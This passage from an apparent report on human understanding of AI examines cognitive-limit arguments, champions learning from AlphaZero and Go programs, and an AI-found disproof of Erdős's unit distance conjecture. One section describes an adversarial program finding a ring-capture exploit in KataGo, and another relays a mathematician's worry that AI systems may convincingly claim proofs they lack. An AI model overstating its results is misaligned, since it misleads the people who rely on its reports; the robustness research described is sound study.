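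Steven Pinker, the psychologist in Walker's dialogue, gave an account of heritability that supports Deutsch's position better than Deutsch's own reply does. Heritability measures how far genetic differences account for the differences within a group, not what any one member could eventually learn. Even if genes largely determined how quickly people learn physics, everyone might still be able to learn it.

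Patel's question matters more for Deutsch's theory than for dependence. If a fifth of adults could never learn quantum theory, the other four-fifths could still check the physicists' work. But some healthy adults would then be able to understand things that others never could, and it would be much harder to believe that no mind could surpass all humans in the same way.

### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

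Several philosophers and linguists have given other reasons to expect limits on human understanding. In the 1970s Noam Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. Drawing on his work on language, he argued that children learn to speak quickly from patchy evidence because they are born expecting languages to have a certain structure. The same expectations would make them bad at learning a language with a very different structure. He often uses the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. The rat has no concept of a prime number, and more practice won't give it one. Chomsky thinks the human ability to do science is similar, and produces good theories only where its built-in tendencies happen to fit the world.

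Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that even a completely general mind, with no built-in tendencies, would be *epistemically bounded*, meaning that its own makeup would restrict what it can think. It would have to state its hypotheses using some stock of concepts, and it would never test a hypothesis it couldn't state. This directly challenges the picture Deutsch takes from Popper, because criticism can only remove guesses that somebody has made. Deutsch would answer that creative people invent new concepts, as physicists did with the electromagnetic field. Fodor doubted that learning ever adds to the basic stock, and thought that new concepts are combinations of old ones.

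In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. He believed that consciousness is produced by some quite ordinary property of the brain to which humans are closed. People know about consciousness by introspection, which shows them nothing about the brain. They know about the brain through the senses, which show them tissue and electrical activity but never an experience. McGinn thought that scientists form new theoretical concepts by extending what they perceive, so no amount of brain science would lead them to the property that connects the brain to consciousness.

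McGinn's argument depends heavily on that last claim, and physics gives some reason to doubt it. Physicists have the concept of a quantum state, although nobody has perceived anything much like one. Chomsky and Fodor have the safer position because they say only that there are limits somewhere, but for the same reason they can't tell anyone which questions to give up on.

### What notation and other people add

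Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick think that these arguments confuse having an accurate theory of something with having an intuitive feel for it, a distinction they draw in *The End of Science?* (2020), written with the physicist Taner Edis. The Scientific American critic says that most physicists don't really understand quantum mechanics and accept it only because it works. Physicists lack an intuitive picture of an electron, but they understand quantum mechanics in the sense used here, because they can explain why a transistor works, find fault with a rival theory and apply the mathematics to new materials, none of which a chimpanzee can do.

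Boudry and his co-authors also object that the pessimists consider only what the unaided brain can do. People use instruments, diagrams, notation, analogies and each other. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but any student who knows Pythagoras' theorem can work out that its diagonal is twice as long as its side, since the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is 2. People can keep inventing such aids and combining them. Boudry and his co-authors therefore argue that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery ought to show that no combination of aids would ever help.

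That is a reasonable demand, and nobody has met it, but it only shifts the burden of proof. Chimpanzees use tools too, and their tools don't get them to quantum theory. Aids extend our understanding only if the person who receives their output can make sense of it. Collaboration is also limited, as Hardwig found with his 99 physicists. The group had all the evidence, but no single member had all of it.

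Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks face the same question about AI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an *alien concept* as one that matters to a machine's computation but that humans fundamentally cannot understand. It sets out the conjecture that no such concepts exist, and a related conjecture that people could understand future AIs given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends inventing words for the concepts machines use, and mentions that researchers have already taught grandmasters some chess concepts from the program AlphaZero.

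Successes like that are encouraging, but they don't rule out alien concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates ideas that humans were unlikely to think of, but can understand once shown them, from concepts that humans can't represent at all. Anything people learn from a machine belongs to the first group.

### Faster minds and better minds

Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) is nearly the same as the disagreement between Deutsch and Rees. A human mind running a million times faster would do a thousand years' thinking in a working day. Bostrom illustrated a difference in quality with elephants and dolphins, whose minds fall short of human ones for reasons other than speed. He also described a *collective superintelligence*, a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group.

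Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all reach the same things, and so could humans if they can build any of them. This resembles Deutsch's third step. But the three differ in what they can do directly, with their own thinking. Bostrom thought that a quality superintelligence could grasp problems that would be out of reach "for all practical purposes" for minds that were merely fast or numerous.

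Bostrom and Deutsch can both be right if people could eventually follow a better mind's thinking but would need far longer than anybody has. Bostrom did not need to show that a fast human mind could never follow it, even with unlimited time, and Deutsch did not claim that people could do so by next year.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) claims to show, through several arguments, that some of an advanced AI's decisions can never be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

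One argument treats an explanation as a compressed copy of whatever produced the decision. It must be shorter than the full system to be useful, and it must include everything relevant to be accurate. But no method can shorten every message without losing information. There are eight three-digit binary strings and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so a method that shortens all eight must give at least two of them the same code. The same counting works for any length. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. If the explanation gives only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also counted. If it gives all hundred along with the network's weights, the applicant learns nothing from it.

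The counting argument correctly shows that some strings are incompressible, but not that any decision people care about is like one of those strings. Yampolskiy acknowledges that an AI could stick to decisions it can explain, but replies that these would sometimes be worse. He also assumes that an explanation has to be 100 percent accurate, which hardly any human explanation is. A doctor can explain a faint by saying that the patient was dehydrated, even though this leaves out nearly everything that happened in the patient's body.

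Another argument is that an accurate explanation may be too long for people to follow. Yampolskiy says an ideal explanation would be a proof that the decision was right, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, the full proof contains 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. No person would read them all, but a strong player might understand the sacrifice from a remark that the king can't escape from the corner, and could then check the remark against a few lines. A long proof puts a decision beyond human understanding only if nobody can find such a short explanation, and Yampolskiy doesn't show that this ever has to happen.

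His remaining arguments are weaker. He predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has tested that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how hard a concept is, and 250 is ten standard deviations above average, where there is nobody to rank. He also points to Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. An AI using the same axioms couldn't prove those statements either, so the theorem gives it no advantage over people.

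Yampolskiy grants that humans and superintelligent machines might be in the same class of computer "given infinite time", but says that people will fail "in practice". Like Deutsch, he therefore allows that speed and memory might be all that separates people from the machines. Deutsch expects technology to close that gap, while Yampolskiy writes about people whose brains have not been enlarged. If Yampolskiy is right about those people, he has described a very large difference in speed.

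### What each answer means for dependence

If Deutsch is right, human and AI understanding don't differ in kind, and people can always learn what an AI knows, provided the knowledge comes as an explanation. But it might not come that way. Deutsch thinks that ordinary AI programs don't create explanations, and one of them could still give correct answers, like the oracle that Heidari and Mohseni imagined. People would then have to find the explanation themselves. Deutsch thinks they could, but we can't tell from his argument how long it would take.

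A gap in speed between AI and humans could therefore leave people dependent for generations, even if every human is a universal explainer. But Deutsch and Pinker give one reason to think this gap may not grow out of control. New knowledge often depends on experiments, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

If Rees, Chomsky and McGinn are right, some questions are beyond human understanding, with or without superhuman AI. This doesn't make anyone dependent at present. If no human can understand how the brain produces consciousness, for example, there is nobody to rely on for an explanation. But if an AI did understand it, people would depend on the AI, and they could not end that dependence by studying harder.

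People might still be able to check some of the AI's answers. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes a situation in which people can see that a far more powerful system succeeds but can't understand how. It argues that this happens when nobody can break the system's strategy into steps small enough for a human mind, but it doesn't establish that the strategies people will care about are like that. And, as with formal proofs, people could only check answers to questions they can state themselves.

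People who couldn't understand an AI's result would struggle to find out which of these situations they were in. A specialist who has failed for ten years doesn't know whether an eleventh would be enough. It would therefore make sense to keep trying, which requires people with the right training. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) raises the concern that officials and institutions will get used to important decisions whose logic they can't follow. It argues for keeping a community of people who can tell when a proof is incomplete or when a formal statement asks the wrong question. Without such people, a society could come to depend permanently on an AI for things its members were capable of learning.

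## Chess and Go: teaching champions what a program knows

Chess is one of the few fields where trained people have had decades to learn from a superhuman AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By the early 2000s top players admitted they could not outplay the best programs running on an ordinary PC, according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024). They kept studying, using the programs as sparring partners and teachers. Researchers have since tried to measure what players have learned from programs in chess and in Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones.

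### How far ahead the programs are

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

Here *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player should score 50 percent against an equally rated opponent, 24 percent against one rated 200 points higher, and 9 percent against one rated 400 points higher. After each game, a top grandmaster's rating changes by ten times the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a draw against someone rated 200 points lower lowers it by 2.6 points. Researchers also use the formula in experiments on supervising AI.

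Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804 points, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind, so either should score about 48 percent against him.

Chess programs have their own rating lists. One comes from CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that has run nearly two million fast games between programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives two more, both for games that start with the pieces shuffled. Hobbyists at Chess Engines Diary (2026) publish a list for Apple computers. The table compares Carlsen's rating with that of Stockfish, a free program at or near the top of all four lists.

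| List | Stockfish's rating | Lead over Carlsen | Games Carlsen would need to score one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, fast games | 3792 | 988 | 296 |
| Banks, 324 starting positions | 3829 | 1025 | 366 |
| Chess Engines Diary, Apple computers | 3859 | 1055 | 435 |
| Banks, fully shuffled starting positions | 4093 | 1289 | 1,670 |

None of these predictions is reliable, because people and programs play in separate groups and no chain of recent games connects them. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would change none of the predictions within that list. Somebody therefore has to choose where the scale starts, and Chess Engines Diary does so by giving an old program, Critter 1.6a, exactly 3050 points. If it had chosen 2850, Stockfish's rating would also be 200 points lower, and Carlsen's predicted score would be about three times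 as high. Still, all four lists put the gap at about 1,000 points or more, roughly Carlsen's lead over a decent club player.

The gap in Go is similar. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That rating can come only from games against other programs, because a human would lose every game. In 2017 an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points.

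### Looking for new concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning in a given position, with a search procedure that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that its network had come to represent many of the concepts that human players use.

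Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to champions. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that somebody can pass to another player, who can use it to solve new problems.

Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction inside the network. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers called activations, and the two layers they searched have up to 16,384 activations each. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

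To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search. They took the continuation that the program rated best in a given position and compared it with one that it rated clearly worse. If *z*⁺ stands for the activations at some step of the better line, *z*⁻ for those at the same step of the worse line and *v* for the weights, they required that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. (The difference has to exceed some margin, or a list of zeros would qualify.) If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among all the lists of weights that met these conditions, they chose the one whose weights, ignoring minus signs, had the smallest sum. This pushes most weights to zero and leaves a simple concept.

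Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 7, 5) in the better line and (2, 9, 1) in the worse one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give the two lines scores of 5 and 1, so the third activation is enough to tell them apart. With thousands of activations and many steps, nobody could find the weights by eye. But finding them is a convex optimisation problem, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so standard software can solve it.

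Most of what AlphaZero learned about chess is also in textbooks, so Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas only in positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61 percent against the weaker. They chose these positions because the stronger version had presumably learned something there late in its training.

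They then tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. For each concept they collected positions in which it explained AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than students trained on the concept. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

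To test whether the remaining concepts were new, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the same network. They then measured how well they could rebuild each concept by combining the most important directions from each set of games. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

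"New" has a narrow meaning here, since an idea that is rare in human games could pass as new even if grandmasters understand it. They may hardly ever get the chance to play it, or may reject it as too risky against a human opponent.

### Four champions and about thirty puzzles each

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four players who have all held world titles. Their 2025 article identifies the players only by number, but Schut (2023) thanks them by name in the earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They were Vladimir Kramnik, who lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006 while world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz, the fastest official form of chess.

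The study had three phases. In the first, each player chose a move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's moves and main continuations. In the third, the player chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. Each player looked at 36 to 48 positions, counting the repeats. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

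| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 even if the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts Schut and colleagues tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

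The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over the 13 concepts in this way implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still above zero by a fair margin, but the evidence is weaker than the article suggests.

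The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, or who studied its moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues made the second comparison with their network students but not with people. The champions may therefore have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, and looked for stranger moves the second time. The researchers mention this possibility, although they think players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

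### Concepts or calculation?

One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to say what a player learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it tempts Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king exposed. As a result, in one continuation White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn is still on h7.

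*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether a missing concept explains such mistakes. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses, but they may have missed a critical move in the variations, in which case they fell short of AlphaZero in calculation. AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than Deep Blue, which examined 200 million a second, but still many more than a person can.

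If the post is right, the study is weaker evidence of a gap in kind. A player with unlimited time could have found the queen sacrifice by working through the variations, just as they could follow every step of a computer simulation. Schut and colleagues think that knowledge matters too, because AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and moves more freely between attacks on different sides of the board. In another puzzle, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen away and slowly regrouped on the other side, which was the only way to keep its advantage. The study can't separate the effects of calculation and knowledge, since a player who has learned where to look also has less to calculate.

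It is also unclear how much the champions understood. Phase 3 tested whether they could extend an idea to new positions, which is part of understanding, but not whether they could explain it. Schut and colleagues say they had trouble putting the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. They described one concept by linking it to ideas players already have, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The players called the ideas clever, but one found the positions "very complicated", and another called a plan "not natural".

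Later work has not settled whether strong chess networks use human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which they call "alien" and which matter more for its strength. But a test may miss a familiar idea that the network stores in a different form, so a low score doesn't show that people couldn't learn what those layers contain.

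### What happened to human play

Most players learn from programs by using them every day, without anyone extracting concepts first. Ratings can't show whether this has made players better, because ratings don't change if everyone improves equally. So Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the choices of strong programs. The quality of play improved fairly steadily over four decades, although the youngest top players gained markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet arrived. The study found that the neural-network programs that followed AlphaZero had made no significant difference to the best players.

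Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player, but a change in style isn't necessarily an improvement. Players already had programs that could beat them, and they were still a long way from learning everything they could from those programs when AlphaZero gave them a better one to study.

In Go, the first superhuman programs were a much greater shock than in chess, and the evidence of learning is stronger. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice in the same position, and rated the human move higher when the difference was smaller. Professionals made significantly better decisions after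 superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these moves became more strongly associated with good play.

Two other studies, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, make it likely that the programs caused the improvement, which a before-and-after comparison alone can't prove. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was roughly stable until a strong program became freely available in 2017. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off, with younger players gaining the most. Shin and colleagues found that players with access to such a program improved significantly, while Korean players doing military service, who had no access, did not. The soldiers act as a control group, which the AlphaZero study lacked, although they may also have had less time to practise.

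Some of the improvement may come from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) notes that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work, and Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where memorising helps most. Memorising doesn't explain all of the improvement, because opponents soon leave the memorised lines and the player must then find good moves alone.

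The 2022 paper also tested whether people pass on what they learn from a machine. In its experiment, each person in a chain saw how the previous one had solved a planning puzzle, and some chains included an algorithm. The people right after the algorithm did better, but the gain soon disappeared further down the chain. If that happened with Go, players would have to keep going back to the program. But the experiment was short and involved strangers, whereas Go players write books and teach students for years.

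### An amateur who beat a superhuman program

In 2023 a human again won a series of games against a top Go program. Kellin Pelrine, an American player one level below the top amateur rank, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

Pelrine worked with Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, who had trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs could beat this program, but it exploited a flaw in KataGo. It got KataGo to build a group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo kept rating its own position as almost certainly winning until it was too late. Pelrine studied the method and learned to use it himself, but he had not become better at Go than the professionals.

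KataGo's developers began training it against this attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including extra training on such positions and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.

This evidence is mainly about checking. KataGo had an excellent record against strong opponents, and a novice choosing whom to trust would have been right to give that record a lot of weight. But strong opponents had no reason to try such an odd plan, so the record didn't reveal a weakness that a competent amateur would have avoided. People can therefore sometimes find mistakes in a system far stronger than they are, though they needed another AI to find this one, and they could recognise it only because anyone can see who has won a game of Go.

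### Learning from a program without catching up

People can learn some skills from superhuman chess and Go programs. Go professionals play better than they did in 2016, and four chess champions probably learned something from AlphaZero's puzzles. But nobody has come close to playing as well as the programs.

The gap remains partly because a concept accounts for only a small part of a program's strength. A champion who learns where to look still can't search like a machine, and four world-class players together covered only 13 concepts. The programs also keep improving. On the Chess Engines Diary list, Stockfish 17 is rated 45 points above Stockfish 16.1, released about half a year earlier.

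Chess could still reverse its dependence on programs. Anyone can check a program's advice by playing the position out, and there are thousands of programs to choose from. Players also do without them during games. Neither player could consult a program when Javokhir Sindarov beat Gukesh with a sacrifice in the title match that ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) describes. Giving up programs in training is much harder for a single player, because rivals who use them would arrive better prepared. Players could agree to ban programs altogether, but only because they want to find out who plays best, not what the best move is. Doctors could not do the same, because they need to find the best diagnosis.

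### Perfect play

Unlike most fields, chess also has a limit to how well anyone can play. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so someone with enough time could work backwards from the final positions to find the correct result of every position. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. A perfect player would never make a position's result worse. The same reasoning applies to Go.

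Nobody can do this for the whole of chess. Bilalić and colleagues put the number of legal positions at about 10⁴⁰. A computer processing a billion billion positions a second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to get through them.

Most experts believe that the starting position in chess is a draw. A perfect player can't be beaten from a drawn position, which limits how far ahead a program can get. If a strong program drew 80 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other 20, it would score 40 percent, which would put the perfect player only about 70 Elo points ahead.

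The best programs may be fairly close to this limit. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 fast games against other strong programs, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 (about 62 percent) and losing 1,358. The high draw rate is only weak evidence, because two players with the same blind spots would also draw a lot. But the programs' lead over people can't grow forever, as it might in a field where there is always more to discover.

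Even when programs can't get any better, it isn't any easier for people to catch up. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. Anyone can look up the right move at each step, and a computer can check that it is right. But after playing through a shorter win of this sort, the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

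Even so, people have learned something from these tables. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn studied perfect play in endings with a rook and a pawn against a rook, and wrote books explaining it through ideas and rules of thumb that human players could use. This took a strong grandmaster a lot of work, even for endings with only five pieces.

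## The unit distance problem: an AI proof absorbed within weeks

AlphaZero didn't explain its moves, so grandmasters had to work out for themselves why they were good. A mathematical proof consists of reasons, so people may be able to learn directly from an AI's proof. This happened in May 2026, when an AI settled a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946.

### Counting pairs one unit apart

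Suppose you draw *n* dots on a sheet of paper and join every two that are exactly one inch apart. The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of lines. Ten dots in a row, an inch apart, give nine lines. A square grid gives more lines per dot. With 23 rows of 23 dots, an inch apart, there are 529 dots and 1,012 lines.

If the grid shrinks until neighbouring dots are 1/√5 of an inch apart, neighbours no longer count, but two dots a chess knight's move apart (two steps one way and one step the other) are exactly an inch apart, because 1² + 2² = 5. A dot in the middle now has eight partners instead of four. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, counts 1,848 lines in this drawing. Shrinking the original grid by a factor of √65 gives 16 partners, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking it by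 a factor of √1105 gives 32.

The number of partners keeps doubling, but the moves get longer, so the grid has to be much larger to fit them. Erdős showed that this method gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. His ceiling is usually written *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. If he was right, every large enough set of *n* dots has fewer than *n*^1.01 pairs one unit apart, and the same holds for any other exponent above 1. Mathematicians had proved only a much higher ceiling, a constant times *n*^(4/3), which dates from 1984. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

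On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, there are sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs exactly distance 1 apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof.

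### How the construction works

The dot *a* steps across and *b* steps up represents the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The number 5 is not prime among these numbers, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is one unit from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Every ordinary prime that splits like this gives more numbers one unit from zero. Two dots are one unit apart whenever their difference is one of these numbers.

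The new proof does the same thing in larger number systems. A number field contains all the fractions, some extra numbers such as *i* or √5, and every number you can get from these by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify a member, which is two for *a* + *bi* and four once √5 is included. In the field with *i* and √5, each member has two versions, one using √5 and the other −√5, and both obey the same arithmetic. The proof uses fields of degree 2*f*, whose members have *f* versions each, not counting mirror images.

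1. Find many members of the field that have size 1 in all *f* versions.
2. Plot members of the field as points, using the *f* versions as coordinates. With suitable scaling, they form a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, fine enough to include the members from step 1.
3. Take the grid points inside a bounded region. Adding a member from step 1 to any of them leads to another grid point nearby, and if the region is well placed, enough of these stay inside it.
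4. Keep only the first coordinate of each point, which flattens the region into the plane. No two points land on the same spot, and every pair from step 3 ends up exactly one unit apart.

The result depends on how fast the numbers of points and partners grow with *f*. Suppose the region holds 1000^*f* points and each has 2^*f* partners. Since 2 is about 1000^0.1, each of the *n* points has about *n*^0.1 partners, so there are roughly *n*^1.1 pairs however large *f* gets. In the new proof the primes stay fixed and the field grows, whereas Erdős in effect kept one field and used more and more primes, so his number of partners grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

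To get enough partners in step 1, suppose that *t* ordinary primes each split into *f* pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from every pair gives 2^(*tf*) products. In most fields these products are sets of numbers called ideals, rather than single numbers. The ideals fall into *h* classes, and only products in the same class can yield the members needed. Some class therefore contains at least 2^(*tf*)/*h* products. If *h* is at most *H*^*f* for some fixed *H* well below 2^*t*, the number of partners grows exponentially with *f*, as required.

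The proof therefore needs infinitely many, ever larger fields in which the same primes split and *h* stays under control. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to get them from class field towers, which are sequences of fields that each contain the one before. The symmetries of a whole tower form a group. If *d* elements generate this group, and at most *d*²/4 equations between them (called relations) define it, the group is infinite and the tower never ends. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25.

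### Why specialists had not looked there

Number theorists had already used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Few of them worked on unit distances, and the people who did mostly believed Erdős's conjecture. They had some evidence for it, since Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved in 2025 that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

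The *Remarks* end with a personal comment from each of the nine authors. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that the right towers exist.

Will Sawin explains why an expert who tried other fields would probably have given up. The natural first attempt is to pick one field and take ever larger regions of it. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever field one picks, so the choice of field seems to make no difference. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree and failed. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

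Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if these experts had been brought together a month earlier and asked for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much effort as they spent reading the AI's. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. But every major tool in the proof was already in the literature. The model's advantage seems to have been that it knew several fields of mathematics and kept going where a person would have stopped, which suggests that it was faster than the experts.

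Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof he proposes "look for a counterexample", then a hint to generalise Erdős's grid, then Sawin's suggestion to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. These might not be enough, but he thinks the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human work on a closely related problem. He calls this wild speculation, but a measure like his could help predict how quickly people will absorb an AI's proof, because an expert who needs only a few hints to rebuild an argument doesn't have much to learn from it.

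### A shorter proof on the same day

The nine mathematicians published their paper on the day of OpenAI's announcement, but they had seen the proof earlier. Their reference list gives 9 May as the access date for Bloom's website, which suggests that they had the proof for at least eleven days. Their paper proves the theorem in only about five pages.

They did this partly by replacing the model's many splitting primes with one, an idea of Sawin's. If a prime's two factors can appear up to *k* times in all, each pair offers *k* + 1 choices instead of two, so with a large enough *k* one prime can replace many. The model had built its towers in steps of degree three, apparently to avoid some complications, but the mathematicians found steps of degree two easier to write down. They also noticed that an earlier paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna made one delicate balancing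 argument in the model's proof unnecessary.

The mathematicians had few complaints about the readability of the original proof, which OpenAI's staff had already used another AI tool to present more clearly. Arul Shankar found it well written and "a very 'human' proof". Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check it because he knew about class field towers, soon convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang thought the checking went smoothly because the complete argument takes a few pages for anyone who has taken a first graduate course in algebraic number theory. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if the digested version had been a bit longer.

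Some mathematicians still had to rely on others to assess the proof. Gowers, who won a Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) for work in other areas, writes that he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. He depended on number theorists much as Hardwig's theorists depended on experimentalists.

Wood's reservations were that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier ideas, and that a published success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. She thinks it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

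### What people did with the proof

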